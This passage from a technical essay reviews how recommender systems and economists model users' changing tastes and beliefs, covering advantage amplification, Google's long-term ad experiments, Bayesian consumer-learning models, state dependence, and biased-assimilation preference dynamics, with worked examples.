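Here $V^*$ is the best achievable value, $\hat V$ is the value the learner computes from the summary, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest expected reward in one step. The cube makes this bound very weak at long horizons. With $\gamma = 0.99$, no policy can earn more than $100\, r_{\max}$ in total, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.00005.

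For a single action, the error $\delta$ can be as large as $\varepsilon r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. The advantage is the gap in value between the best action and the second best. If it exceeds $2\delta$ everywhere, the errors never change which action looks best, so they do no harm. Where it is smaller, the wrong action can look better, and a user who keeps returning to such states loses a little each time. More data of the same kind doesn't remove this error, because it comes from what the summary leaves out. A richer summary would remove it, but would not remove the confusion between taste and belief.

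### Repeating an action, or charging for a switch

The proposed remedy, advantage amplification, widens the gaps in value between actions rather than improving the state estimate. In its simplest form, the recommender commits to an action for $k$ steps. If the best action stays best throughout, a wrong choice repeats its loss at every step, which multiplies the gap by $k$ before discounting. Discounting reduces that factor slightly to $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 4.9 for $k = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

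The price is that the recommender can't change course during a run. That costs little if the user changes slowly, which the analysis expresses by a number $L$, the most that the value of an action can change in the step after the recommender takes it. The best policy that repeats every action $k$ times loses at most $2kL/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the best unrestricted policy. Where the original advantage $A$ is at least $2kL$, the new advantage $A_k$ satisfies

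$$A_k \ge A\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i \;-\; 2L\sum_{i=1}^{k} i\,\gamma^i \;-\; \frac{2kL}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term is the gain from repetition, and its sum equals the factor just given. The second accounts for the advantage shrinking during the run, and the third is the loss of flexibility.

Both deductions vanish as $L$ approaches zero, but $L$ is far from zero for the simulated user in the main experiment. With $\gamma = 0.99$, showing one Kale item at $s = 0.5$ raises the value of showing another by more than 1, so $L$ is more than 1 and the permitted loss for $k = 5$ is more than 1,000. The best plan earns less than 300 in total. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about this experiment, and the case for repetition there rests on the experimental results.

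A gentler version subtracts a fictitious switching cost $T$ from the reward whenever the recommender changes its action. The recommender then repeats its action until the accumulated gain from switching exceeds $T$, but it can still react to a rare event that makes a switch clearly worthwhile. For problems with two actions, Mladenov and colleagues prove that the advantage under the switching cost is at least $2T$ wherever the original advantage is large enough.

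To test both methods, the team gave the learner the true satisfaction level plus random noise, and varied the amount of noise. The learner sorted satisfaction into 50 bands and estimated a value for each action in each band from 30,000 steps of random exploration. The team trained ten policies for every setting and evaluated each on 100 simulated runs of 1,000 steps. In one example with noise and no amplification, the estimated values of Choc and Kale were practically indistinguishable except at the highest satisfaction levels, and the policies performed extremely poorly. Repeating actions three or five times improved performance by up to almost a factor of two at $\gamma = 0.99$. Switching costs of 1, 2 and 3 helped less, and setting the cost too high gave worse results than having no switching cost.

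The team suspects that repetition also helped by changing the training data. Some arithmetic supports this. When a random policy picks each item separately, the standard deviation of $p$ is about 2.3, so the data mostly covers middling satisfaction. When it picks items in runs of five, the standard deviation at the end of a run is about 5.1, so the data also shows how very satisfied and very dissatisfied users behave.

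A second experiment gave every item a "kaleness" score between 0 and 1. The recommender set a target score and presented seven items to nudge the user towards those near the target. Repetition helped by a similar amount.

### What the satisfaction variable stands for

Mladenov and colleagues describe $p$ as the user's "learned perception" of the recommender, and the equation fits that description. Once the starting value has faded, $(1-\beta)p$ is a weighted average of the user's past items, with Kale counted as +1, Choc as −1 and recent items given the most weight. A user who kept such an average would have a running estimate of how good the feed is, which is a belief.

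The same equation describes an appetite just as well. A person who has had a lot of Choc may be tired of the whole feed even though she knows what it contains. On this reading, each item raises or lowers her appetite, the effect wears off at rate $\beta$, and her engagement is still $s\mu_a$. The numbers in the model stay the same, so the two readings are observationally equivalent.

In Choc-Kale, the hundredth item adds as much to $p$ as the first. This counts against the simplest kind of learning, in which a user applies Bayes' rule to a feed of fixed quality, as in consumer-learning models, and gives each new item less weight as evidence accumulates. But a user who thinks the feed keeps changing could still be learning, so this detail doesn't rule out the belief reading.

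The model's definite answers depend on conditions that the team imposed. It has one hidden dimension, so if a user's beliefs and appetite both change, the changes appear as one combined number. The learning curve is set in advance, including the assumption that a Choc item pushes $p$ down exactly as far as a Kale item pushes it up. The curve also fixes the scale. Halving everyone's satisfaction and doubling both values of $\mu$ would predict the same engagement, and only the decision to set satisfaction at 0.5 when $p$ is zero rules this out. Someone must also label the items as Choc or Kale beforehand.

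The model also assumes that engagement is proportional to satisfaction, which implies that Choc gets four times as much engagement as Kale however satisfied the user is. This prediction is testable. If people who saw a lot of Kale came to like it more relative to Choc, the ratio would fall and the model would be wrong. The model can represent a general rise or fall in engagement with everything, but not a change in *relative* taste, such as coming to prefer politics to other news.

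Some of these numbers needn't be assumed if the recommender can observe satisfaction, say through a survey that measures it perfectly. The log-odds of satisfaction equal $\tau p$, so the equation for $p$ becomes

$$\log\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}} = \beta \log\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} + \tau a_t$$

In the table, the first Kale item raises the log-odds from 0 to 0.25, so $\tau$ is 0.25. The second raises them to 0.475, so $\beta$ is (0.475 − 0.25)/0.25 = 0.9. Dividing average engagement by satisfaction then gives $\mu$ for each kind of item. With noise, the same approach would need many more readings.

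*RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu et al., 2021) describes software that can do this for richer models. A modeller specifies how users choose and how their states change, declares which variables are observable, and estimates the unknown parameters from data. If the modeller declares satisfaction observable, those parameters can include users' interests and how sensitive their satisfaction is to what they see. For variables that stay hidden, the software offers approximate Bayesian methods, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples of the plausible values. But the modeller still supplies the structure. Even a perfect record of satisfaction, which would give the exact sensitivity of $s$ to Kale, would not show whether $s$ is a belief about the feed or an appetite for it.

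### Google's advertising experiments

Most of the evidence for a slow hidden state comes from advertising. Mladenov and colleagues cite experiments on Google's search ads and a YouTube test in which more varied recommendations produced slow, persistent changes in engagement. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how they measured "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness", in which people become less or more likely to click on ads.

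An ordinary experiment gives a random test group a new treatment B while a control group keeps the existing treatment A. If B shows more and worse ads, the test group will click on a smaller share of them from the first day because the ads are worse. Any change in the users themselves is usually much smaller than this immediate effect, which also varies with the season and with other updates to the system. The Google team found it basically impossible to separate the two effects by modelling.

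They instead added a post-period after the test, in which both groups get A. Suppose the test group clicks on 4 percent of ads during the test and 4.8 percent in the post-period, while the control group clicks on 5 percent in both. The groups differed only by chance at the outset and now get the same treatment, so the remaining gap of 0.2 points, if it is larger than chance would produce, comes from what the test group experienced during the test. A pre-period, in which everyone gets A before the test, checks that the groups started out alike.

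A post-period gives no result until the test is over, which can take months. The team therefore ran a second experiment alongside the first. Every day it drew a new random sample of browsers from a large pool that almost always gets A, and gave them B for that day only. Comparing each day's sample with the long-term B group on the same day shows how much months of B have changed people, while the change is still happening.

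Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each group, the propensity to click rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads. Exponential curves with the same learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. A typical study lasted about three months. The Choc-Kale equation for $p$ produces the same shape, because $p$ approaches its final value exponentially when the diet is constant. The studies also resemble advantage amplification, because the team held one treatment fixed for months to make a small effect visible.

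Because of these results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years. Gwern (2017), in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, quotes the team's account of one of these cuts, which Google extended to another 10 percent of traffic each week for ten weeks. In each group, click rates rose as soon as the cut took effect and then kept climbing. The team estimated that the cuts as a whole would raise revenue in the long term. Short tests can badly understate such effects. Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, kept almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora in nine groups with different amounts of advertising for 21 months. The listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a month-long experiment would have suggested.

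These experiments are strong evidence that exposure changes later behaviour. They are weaker evidence about the form of the hidden state, because the Google team measured learning across groups and not for each user. If 2 percent of the people who still look at ads stopped abruptly and permanently each day, the group average would follow a smooth exponential curve even though nobody changed gradually. Mladenov and colleagues acknowledge that such curves can hide individual differences, but argue that the average is still useful when nothing better is available.

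Users who leave also complicate the results. The team responds to worries about bias in long-lived cookies (the browser files that identify users) by noting that ad quality predicts the measured effects and has no obvious reason to predict a flaw in the cookies. That is a fair reply about technical faults, but it is weaker against attrition, since bad ads could well affect who keeps using the site. Gwern makes a related complaint about the mobile results, that users' favourable response combines less attrition, more activity and less ad blindness in unknown proportions.

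Even with no attrition, a lasting change need not be a change in taste. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes users changing their "inherent propensity" to click, and also calls the process "user learning". Someone who has seen poor ads for three months may expect the next one to be poor, may have come to dislike ads, or may have got into the habit of not looking at that part of the page. A post-period, in which both groups see the same ads, doesn't rule out any of these explanations.

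The effects depended on the relevance of the ads that people had seen or clicked and on the quality of the pages the ads led to. This slightly favours learning, because relevance and quality are good evidence about whether the next click will be worthwhile. But a run of bad pages can also put a person off advertising altogether. Watching how fast the gap closes once both groups get A wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because in the Choc-Kale equations the gap in $p$ shrinks by the factor $\beta$ at each step whether $p$ is a belief or an appetite. A better test, as in the politics example, is to tell a random half of each group the truth about the ads. That should close the gap at once if the test group had merely learned to expect poor ones.

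## Consumer-learning models: fixed tastes and changing beliefs

Economists who study shopping have long modelled belief updating, which Google's ad experiments could not isolate. The economists' models represent belief as a separate variable and specify how evidence changes it. In the best-known example, *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Erdem and Keane (1996) studied how people choose among brands without knowing how good each one is.

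### Erdem and Keane's detergent buyers

Each brand in the model has a true quality that never changes, and buyers never change how much they care about quality. A buyer starts with a rough idea of each brand's quality, which the model represents as a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Using a brand gives her a noisy signal of its quality, because a detergent may remove one stain and fail on the next. Advertisements give her signals too. She revises her expectations by Bayes' rule and then chooses a brand.

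In the forward-looking version of the model, an unfamiliar brand has some value as an experiment, because a buyer can keep buying it if it turns out well and drop it if it doesn't. But buyers may also dislike risk. If the utility of quality $x$ is proportional to $x - rx^2$, a brand with expected quality $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ is worth $m - r(m^2 + \sigma^2)$ on average, so uncertainty lowers its value by $r\sigma^2$. A buyer can therefore prefer a familiar brand to one she expects to be slightly better, which is how buyers in the model become loyal to brands without any change in their tastes.

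Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013), in *Learning Models*, review this model and the literature that followed it. Erdem and Keane built the model, so the review is partly a defence of it. For their data, they followed 167 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, for 51 weeks, tracking their purchases of liquid detergent and using television meters to record which ads they saw. Three of the seven brands had entered the market within the previous few years, so the households had something to learn about them.

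Erdem and Keane compared their learning model with a standard one that summarizes each household's history in a "loyalty" score, an average of past purchases weighted toward the most recent. The loyalty model scored 7,531 on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters (lower is better). A myopic version of the learning model scored 7,384, and the forward-looking version scored 7,378.

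This favours the learning model over just one rival, the loyalty model. As Ching and colleagues describe the loyalty model, households differ in their underlying attraction to each brand only because of their purchase histories. In the learning model, they also differ because they happen to receive different signals. That extra variation may explain some of the better fit.

Erdem and Keane also simulated an advertising increase that raised a household's weekly chance of seeing an ad for one brand, Surf, from 23 to 70 percent. Surf's market share hardly moved for about four months, but the effect was substantial after seven or eight. Nobody's tastes change in this simulation, so a seller with a long horizon can profit by changing consumers' beliefs alone, while a myopic seller would see little reason to advertise.

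### Weights that shrink and weights that stay the same

Suppose a buyer expects quality $m_{n-1}$, with variance $\sigma_{n-1}^2$, and then has an experience $x_n$ that measures the true quality with noise of variance $\omega^2$. Bayes' rule gives

$$m_n = m_{n-1} + k_n\,(x_n - m_{n-1}), \qquad k_n = \frac{\sigma_{n-1}^2}{\sigma_{n-1}^2+\omega^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_{n-1}^2}+\frac{1}{\omega^2}$$

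She moves a fraction $k_n$ of the way from her old expectation towards the new experience. If her initial variance and the noise variance are both 1, the first experience gets a weight of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and her variance falls to 1/2. The second gets (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3, the third gets 1/4, and the $n$th gets $1/(n+1)$. Her expectation is always the plain average of her starting guess and every experience so far, so the order of the experiences doesn't matter.

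Now consider a second buyer, who knows exactly what she is getting but whose taste moves a third of the way towards each new experience:

$$\theta_n = \theta_{n-1} + \tfrac{1}{3}(x_n - \theta_{n-1})$$

Both buyers start at 0 and have four good experiences ($x = 1$) followed by a bad one ($x = 0$).

| Experience | Learner's weight | Learner's expectation | Drifter's weight | Drifter's taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
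| 1 (good) | 1/2 | 0.50 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| 2 (good) | 1/3 | 0.67 | 1/3 | 0.56 |
| 3 (good) | 1/4 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.70 |
| 4 (good) | 1/5 | 0.80 | 1/3 | 0.80 |
| 5 (bad) | 1/6 | 0.67 | 1/3 | 0.53 |

After the fourth experience, the learner and the drifter are at nearly the same point. The bad experience then lowers the learner by 0.13 and the drifter by 0.27. If it came after twenty good ones, the learner would fall by only 0.04 and the drifter by 0.33. After two good and two bad experiences, the learner is at 0.40 in either order, while the drifter is at 0.25 if the bad ones come last and 0.56 if the good ones do.

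Shop records show which brand a household bought, but not how well the wash went. Erdem and Keane therefore simulate many possible sequences of signals and average over them. Comparing new and experienced buyers separates the parameters. Households that have used every brand many times have little left to learn, so their choices show how much they value each one. Newer buyers' choices show how people learn. If a single use changes their behaviour a lot, they must have known little beforehand and found the experience informative.

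This contrast rules out a taste that moves a constant fraction of the way each time, but not one that moves less with each repetition. If the drifter moved 1/2 of the way, then 1/3, then 1/4, her column in the table would be identical to the learner's. Shrinking responses are therefore evidence of learning only if one assumes that changes in taste don't shrink in the same way.

### Correct beliefs don't drift on average

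In the politics example, where 37.5 percent of feeds were good and users knew it, exposure left the average click rate unchanged. More generally, a Bayesian's beliefs form a martingale, as *Divisible Updating* puts it, meaning her current estimate equals the average of the estimates she may hold next. If she expected tomorrow's evidence to raise her estimate on average, she would raise it today.

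An outside observer can use this rule only if the user's beliefs are calibrated, meaning that things she considers 30 percent likely happen 30 percent of the time. Average expectations across a large group then don't move in a predictable direction. The group has to include people who gave up after a bad experience, because those who stayed had good luck. Choices can change even when average expectations stay the same. In Erdem and Keane's model, demand for a new brand can rise in this case because experience reduces the risk of buying it.

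Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that the amount of movement is limited as well, because a Bayesian's expected movement in beliefs equals her expected reduction in uncertainty. If movement is measured as the squared change in the learner's expectation, her first experience produces an expected movement of 1/2 and reduces her variance from 1 to 1/2. The second produces 1/6 and reduces her variance from 1/2 to 1/3. Over any number of experiences, her expected total movement can't exceed her initial variance of 1. The drifter's total movement has no limit. If her experiences vary around a constant level with variance 1, the total eventually grows by about 0.13 with each one.

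But people fail this test even when researchers measure beliefs directly. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied it to wage expectations in a nationally representative American survey and found that average movement was 518 percent of the average reduction in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, used an experiment and data from betting and financial markets, and found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A feed of short items probably supplies mostly weak evidence, so its users' beliefs may move more than Bayes' rule allows. Their clicks would then fail the test for fixed tastes even if only their beliefs had changed.

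Errors in buyers' starting beliefs cause a different problem, because correcting them produces predictable movement without any change in taste. If buyers initially underrate a brand by 1 and learn with successive weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, their average expectation rises by 1/2, then 1/6, then 1/12. Erdem and Keane found it difficult to estimate what buyers expected of a brand before trying it, so they set this prior expectation equal to the average true quality of all the brands. Their model therefore assumed that starting beliefs were right on average, which is the condition under which predictable movement can indicate a change in taste.

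A recommender also chooses which examples of its content the user sees. Suppose a feed leads with its best political articles and the user takes them to be typical. She will expect the political coverage as a whole to be better than it is, and will click on it more. An observer who assumed she was seeing a random sample of the articles could mistake the extra clicks for a growing taste for politics.

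### When a learner looks like a drifter

In Erdem and Keane's model, buyers think a brand's quality is fixed. Suppose instead that a user thinks quality changes each period by a random amount with variance 1/6, while the noise in each experience still has variance 1. Before each new experience, she adds 1/6 to the variance of her belief about quality, because what she learned earlier may be out of date.

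If she starts with a variance of 1, her weights are 0.50, 0.40, 0.36, 0.35 and 0.34, and they approach 1/3. At that point her variance before an experience is 1/2, so the weight is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3. The experience reduces her variance to 1/3, and the possible change in quality adds 1/6, which brings it back to 1/2. If her variance is 1/2 from the start, her weight is exactly 1/3 every time:

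$$m_n = m_{n-1} + \tfrac{1}{3}(x_n - m_{n-1})$$

This is the drifter's equation with $m$ in place of $\theta$. If clicks depend on $m$ in one model the same way they depend on $\theta$ in the other, the two models are observationally equivalent for any series of experiences. Her dislike of risk doesn't distinguish the models, because her uncertainty is the same each time she chooses.

Any constant weight $k$ between 0 and 1 can be interpreted this way, provided the user thinks that quality changes each period with variance $\omega^2 k^2/(1-k)$. The Choc-Kale user, whose running average gives each new item a weight of 0.1, could be a Bayesian who thinks that the feed's quality changes each period with a variance about 1/90 of the noise variance of a single item. Users have good reason to think that a feed changes, since the company keeps retraining the recommender.

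The equivalence depends on the user having one experience per period. If she is learning and misses three periods, her variance grows from 1/2 to 1 and her next experience gets a weight of 1/2, while a drifting taste still moves by 1/3. This difference arises only if tastes don't become easier to change after a break. If they did, the drifting taste would match the learner again.

Forgetting has a similar effect. Suppose the user thinks that quality is fixed, but each past experience loses a third of its influence whenever a new one arrives. Starting with the newest experience, the influences are 1, 2/3, 4/9 and so on. They add up to 3 once the history is long, so the newest experience has a third of the total. Ching and colleagues describe a model of this kind by Mehta, Rajiv and Srinivasan (2004), in which shoppers forget more as time passes. Because the order and timing of experiences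 matter when people forget, the loyalty model's emphasis on recent purchases does not by itself show that tastes are changing.

These differences also affect how long an optimizer can gain from influencing a user. If she thinks quality is fixed, it can influence her mainly during her first few experiences, because later ones hardly change her beliefs. A user who gives each new experience a constant weight responds as much to the thousandth item as to the tenth, whether she is learning or her tastes are drifting, so an optimizer can gain from influencing her for as long as she uses the feed.

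### Loyal buyers, or buyers who always differed

In the cases described so far, each person's past experience actually affects her later choices, which economists call state dependence. Records can appear to show state dependence even when nobody changes and people simply differ from one another.

If half of all shoppers choose brand A with probability 0.8 on every purchase and the other half choose it with probability 0.2, the probability of choosing A among all shoppers is 0.5. Among those who chose A last time it is 0.68, because most of them belong to the first half. After two purchases of A in a row it is 0.76, and after three it is 0.79. The increases shrink from 0.18 to 0.08 to 0.03, as they would if shoppers were learning that A is good. The order of past purchases doesn't matter either, just as in Erdem and Keane's model. But the shoppers here learn nothing, and the probability rises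 only because their purchase records help an observer tell which kind of shopper each person is.

Ching and colleagues describe a result by the econometrician Gary Chamberlain that generalizes this point. In models of choice between distinct options, some distribution of hidden differences between people can always explain the data without any state dependence. In the extreme case, every shopper could start out with her own fixed schedule of purchases. Any test for state dependence therefore needs assumptions about how people differ, and so does any test for learning, which is one form of state dependence.

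In *Disentangling Preferences and Learning in Brand Choice Models*, Shin, Misra and Horsky (2012) argue that this confusion carries over to models of Bayesian learners. A model that doesn't account for differences in people's preferences can overestimate or underestimate learning. The two-type example shows how overestimation arises. Underestimation could arise if shoppers discover that a detergent is strongly scented. Those who like scent buy more of the detergent and the others buy less, so a model that assumes everyone has the same taste for scent might show no effect from the discovery.

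Shin and colleagues therefore combine purchase records with survey answers about preferences. *Observed and Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity in Brand-Choice Models* also combines survey answers with purchase records from the same individuals. The survey answers improved the model's predictions considerably. They also showed that the standard model had overestimated brand loyalty and underestimated how much people's brand preferences mattered.

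Surveys of this kind help to distinguish people whose experiences changed them from people who always differed, but they are less useful for separating taste from belief. A shopper who says she prefers brand A may care about what A does well, or she may merely expect it to work better than B. Measuring beliefs requires asking people about them, preferably more than once. In a 2005 study that Ching and colleagues also review, Erdem, Keane and two colleagues did something close to this with people shopping for a computer. Participants rated each brand in every period before they bought. In the model, a large change in ratings after people consulted a source implied that they considered that source accurate.

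Purchases made before the records begin also cause problems. If a household has bought the same brand for ten years, its first recorded purchase appears to have caused the second. Erdem and Keane used the first two of their three years of data to estimate what each household already knew. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) find in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction* that popular, simple treatments of this problem can bias the estimated effect of past purchases by a factor of up to 2 to 2.5, even in fairly long records. Recommenders have a similar gap in their data because new users have been watching and reading elsewhere for years.

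Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, tested learning against two other explanations of why people keep buying the same brand: loyalty, in which buying a brand directly makes it more attractive next time, and the effort of searching for alternatives. They concluded that their data, on margarine and frozen orange juice, were consistent with loyalty but not with search or learning. In one test, a brand's appeal depends on whether the household bought it last time, on how often it has bought the brand overall, and on the two multiplied together. If people were learning, the latest purchase should matter less to those with more experience, which would make the coefficient on this last term negative, but it was close to zero.

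Ching and colleagues reply that the test assumes the effect of the last purchase changes by the same amount with every additional one, when most of the learning happens in the first few purchases. With the numbers used earlier, the first experience reduces a buyer's variance by 1/2, the second by 1/6, the third by 1/12 and the tenth by 1/110. They also point out that a new buyer's latest purchase can make the brand less attractive if it disappointed her. The coefficient can therefore be close to zero even when people are learning.

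The reply shows that Dubé and colleagues did not rule out learning, but it doesn't explain away their finding. If the last purchase still makes a brand more attractive to people who have bought it dozens of times, learning about a fixed quality can't be the reason. Ching and colleagues accept that habits or switching costs may also contribute. They also note that learners who forget, or who face products that change, would keep responding to recent experience. The user with a constant weight of 1/3 is one such learner, so the finding doesn't exclude changing beliefs. Most shoppers already know margarine well, so a lack of learning there would reveal little about a feed that someone joined last week.

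Models that combine several explanations have a similar problem. Ching and colleagues review Osborne's (2011) study of laundry detergent, which found evidence of both learning and switching costs. Osborne measured switching costs as the effect of the last purchase that remained after accounting for learning. But his learning model didn't allow for consumers giving extra weight to recent evidence. If they do, the resulting effect would be counted as a switching cost. Stockpiling is another rival explanation. Ching and colleagues report that a learning model and a stockpiling model, fitted to essentially the same purchase data, did about equally well and made very similar predictions.

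*The Asymmetric Information Model of State Dependence* proposes a sharper test, based on a change that doesn't alter the difference in value between two options. Such a change has no effect on repeat purchases if they come from taste, but it can if people know less about the option they didn't choose last time and must decide whether to look into it. Suppose two news feeds improve equally. A user who knows both feeds well has no new reason to prefer either, but one who sees only that her own feed has improved has less reason to check the other and becomes more likely to stay. The test still relies on assumptions, most importantly that users value the two improvements equally.

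### How much people care about the future

In models of people who plan ahead, an analyst also can't distinguish how much someone likes an option from how much she expects to gain by trying it.

Suppose users choose between a familiar channel, whose value is always 0, and a new one. In the first week, 60 percent of them choose the new channel. Half of those who try it find it good and half find it bad. In the second and last week, users who found it good choose it with probability 0.9, those who found it bad with probability 0.1, and those who never tried it with probability 0.5. The choice model is a softmax with two options, so if users choose the new channel with probability $p$, choosing it is worth $\ln(p/(1-p))$ more than choosing the familiar one.

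In the first week this difference is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If users are myopic, 0.41 is how much more they expect to enjoy the new channel. By the second week, users who still haven't tried it choose it half the time, so the difference has fallen to 0. Since they have had no new evidence, the fall looks like a change in taste.

If users plan ahead, part of the 0.41 may be the value of finding out. In this choice model, the expected value of the second week is −ln of the probability of choosing the familiar channel. For users who tried the new channel, that is the average of −ln 0.1 and −ln 0.9, or 1.20. For the others it is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The information is therefore worth 0.51 in the second week. If $u$ is the expected enjoyment in the first week and $\beta$ is the user's own discount factor, the data require only that

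$$u + 0.51\,\beta = 0.41$$

If the discount factor $\beta$ is 0, $u$ is 0.41 and users' tastes changed between the weeks. If $\beta$ is about 0.8, $u$ is 0 in both weeks and users made the extra choices in the first week only out of curiosity. Every other discount factor from 0 to 1 also fits the data, with its own value of $u$.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, show how far this problem extends, building on a result they credit to the economist John Rust. To recover payoffs from choices, the analyst must first fix the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on choice, and the present and future value of one reference option. Exactly one set of remaining payoffs then fits the data, but if those quantities are fixed differently, another set fits equally well. They also cite a proof by Manski that any model of people who plan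 ahead is observationally equivalent to a model of people who don't.

Researchers respond by adding restrictions. In the example, if we assume that users who haven't tried the channel expect the same enjoyment in both weeks, $u$ is 0 and $\beta$ is about 0.8. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, study restrictions like this one, which set two payoffs equal in situations where the future prospects differ. They prove that one such restriction in general only narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, provided one excludes values near 1. Many applied researchers had thought it was enough to identify the discount factor. Over longer horizons, $\beta$ appears in the equation many times, so more than one value can solve it. These restrictions do imply patterns of behaviour that data can contradict, whereas the unrestricted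 model fits any pattern of choices.

Abbring and Daljord credit Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) with showing that the data identify a single discount factor under the stronger assumption that payoffs follow a known parametric formula. They also report that if the analyst assumes almost nothing about the distribution of the random influences on choice, the data are consistent with every discount factor from 0 up to 1.

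Even a model that identifies the discount factor in theory may estimate it poorly. Erdem and Keane estimated a weekly discount factor of 1.001, with a standard error of 0.02. At a weekly factor of 0.98, about one standard error lower, a benefit a year away would be worth 35 percent of an immediate one, while at a factor of 1 the two would be worth the same. They fixed the factor at 0.995 instead.

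These theorems also assume that people correctly foresee how their choices affect what happens next. Magnac and Thesmar call this a strong assumption and adopt it to focus on the other unknowns. New users of a feed may well be wrong about what it will show them, so the analyst must also specify their beliefs. The assumption that settled the example, that enjoyment is the same in both weeks, rules out the change of taste that a recommender's designers would want to detect.

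## Linear preference dynamics: what ratings can reveal

In the consumer-learning models, tastes stay fixed and beliefs change. In other models, the items in the feed change the user's taste directly, and beliefs play no part. A vector $x$ describes her taste, and a vector $q$ (not the probability $q$ in the politics example) describes each item. One entry of $q$ might measure how political an item is, and the matching entry of $x$ how much she likes politics. Her rating is $q \cdot x$, the sum of the products of matching entries. The rating can represent stars out of five or behaviour such as watch time.

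### Biased assimilation

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a user whose taste moves towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes. This is called biased assimilation. All vectors have length 1, so ratings run from −1 to 1. After each item, her taste becomes

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde x_{t+1}}{\|\tilde x_{t+1}\|}, \qquad \tilde x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,(q_t \cdot x_t)\,q_t$$

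The step size $\eta$ sets how impressionable she is, and the division restores the length to 1.

If the recommender keeps showing one item, its rating $r_t$ follows

$$\frac{1}{r_t^2} - 1 = (1+\eta)^{-2t}\left(\frac{1}{r_0^2} - 1\right)$$

(The paper's statement of this result has $-t$ in the exponent, but its proof gives $-2t$.) With $\eta = 0.5$, an item that starts at 0.20 rises to 0.29, 0.42, 0.57, 0.72 and 0.84, and approaches 1. Its total shortfall from a perfect score is about 3.1 points, compared with about 0.2 for an item that starts at 0.9. Choosing the lower-rated item therefore loses only about 3 points, even over a million recommendations.

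This makes maximizing one user's ratings nearly trivial. The recommender can show her any item she likes at all, because she will come to love it. It doesn't have to plan ahead, and it needs almost no information about her.

The recommender does need to avoid items the user dislikes, since their ratings fall towards −1. Dean and Morgenstern's solution uses two items that point in roughly opposite directions, one of which she likes. The recommender picks one at random, shows it a set number of times and adds up the ratings. If the total is negative, it switches permanently to the other item. The expected shortfall then grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations, even when ratings are noisy.

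In earlier work on the same equation, everyone saw the same content, and people split into two opposed camps. Under personalized recommendations, each user's tastes instead converge on the item the recommender chose for her. If there are fewer items than users, the population's tastes become less varied. Dean and Morgenstern call this "mode collapse".

### Holding a taste still, and recovering where it began

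Dean and Morgenstern propose a different objective, which rewards the recommender for keeping $x_t$ close to the initial taste $x_0$. Repeating the item closest to $x_0$ fails because the user's taste drifts all the way to that item, but recommending a random mix of items can keep it closer to $x_0$.

Suppose a user's taste is (1, 0), and the recommender has two items at 30 degrees on either side of it, (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). With $\eta = 0.1$, showing one item turns her taste by about 2.3 degrees, and showing the other turns it almost exactly back. To see whether this balance lasts, take the average of $qq^\top$ over the mix:

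$$\Sigma = \sum_i \alpha_i\, q_i q_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the probability of showing item $i$. The average push on a taste $x$ is $\eta\Sigma x$. It stretches her taste three times as strongly along (1, 0) as across it, so an accidental deviation shrinks when the length returns to 1. If the items were 60 degrees away on either side, the two entries would swap places and deviations would grow. She would end up loving one item and hating the other.

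In general, taste converges to the dominant eigenvector of $\Sigma$, the direction that $\Sigma$ stretches most. Dean and Morgenstern show how to check whether some mix of items makes $x_0$ that eigenvector. The items have to surround $x_0$, and enough of the weight has to fall on items close to it. Their convergence result also assumes that the user becomes less impressionable over time, with a step size of $\eta/(t+s)$. With a constant step size, her taste keeps fluctuating. The guarantee is loose, since it becomes informative only after nearly $30s$ recommendations, and $s$ has to be large.

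Another drawback of the mix is that both items are rated only 0.87 each time, whereas repeating either one would raise its rating towards 1. A recommender that maximizes ratings would therefore not choose the mix.

The recommender needs $x_0$ to design the mix, and must infer it from ratings that its own recommendations have altered. Dean and Morgenstern prove that exact ratings identify $x_0$ locally if the items shown span the space and so test every direction of taste. "Locally" means that no other taste close to $x_0$ would produce the same ratings.

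Under these assumptions, a recommender can also rule out distant tastes, because it can calculate from each rating how much the item changed the user. Suppose $\eta = 0.5$ and a user rates the item (1, 0) at 0.8 and then (0, 1) at 0.447. Her first coordinate was initially 0.8, the same as her first rating. The item then added 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to that coordinate, and restoring the length to 1 divided both coordinates by $\sqrt{1 + (2\eta+\eta^2) \times 0.8^2} = 1.342$. Her second coordinate was therefore initially 0.447 × 1.342 = 0.6. A recommender that assumed her taste was fixed would have estimated her second coordinate at 0.447.

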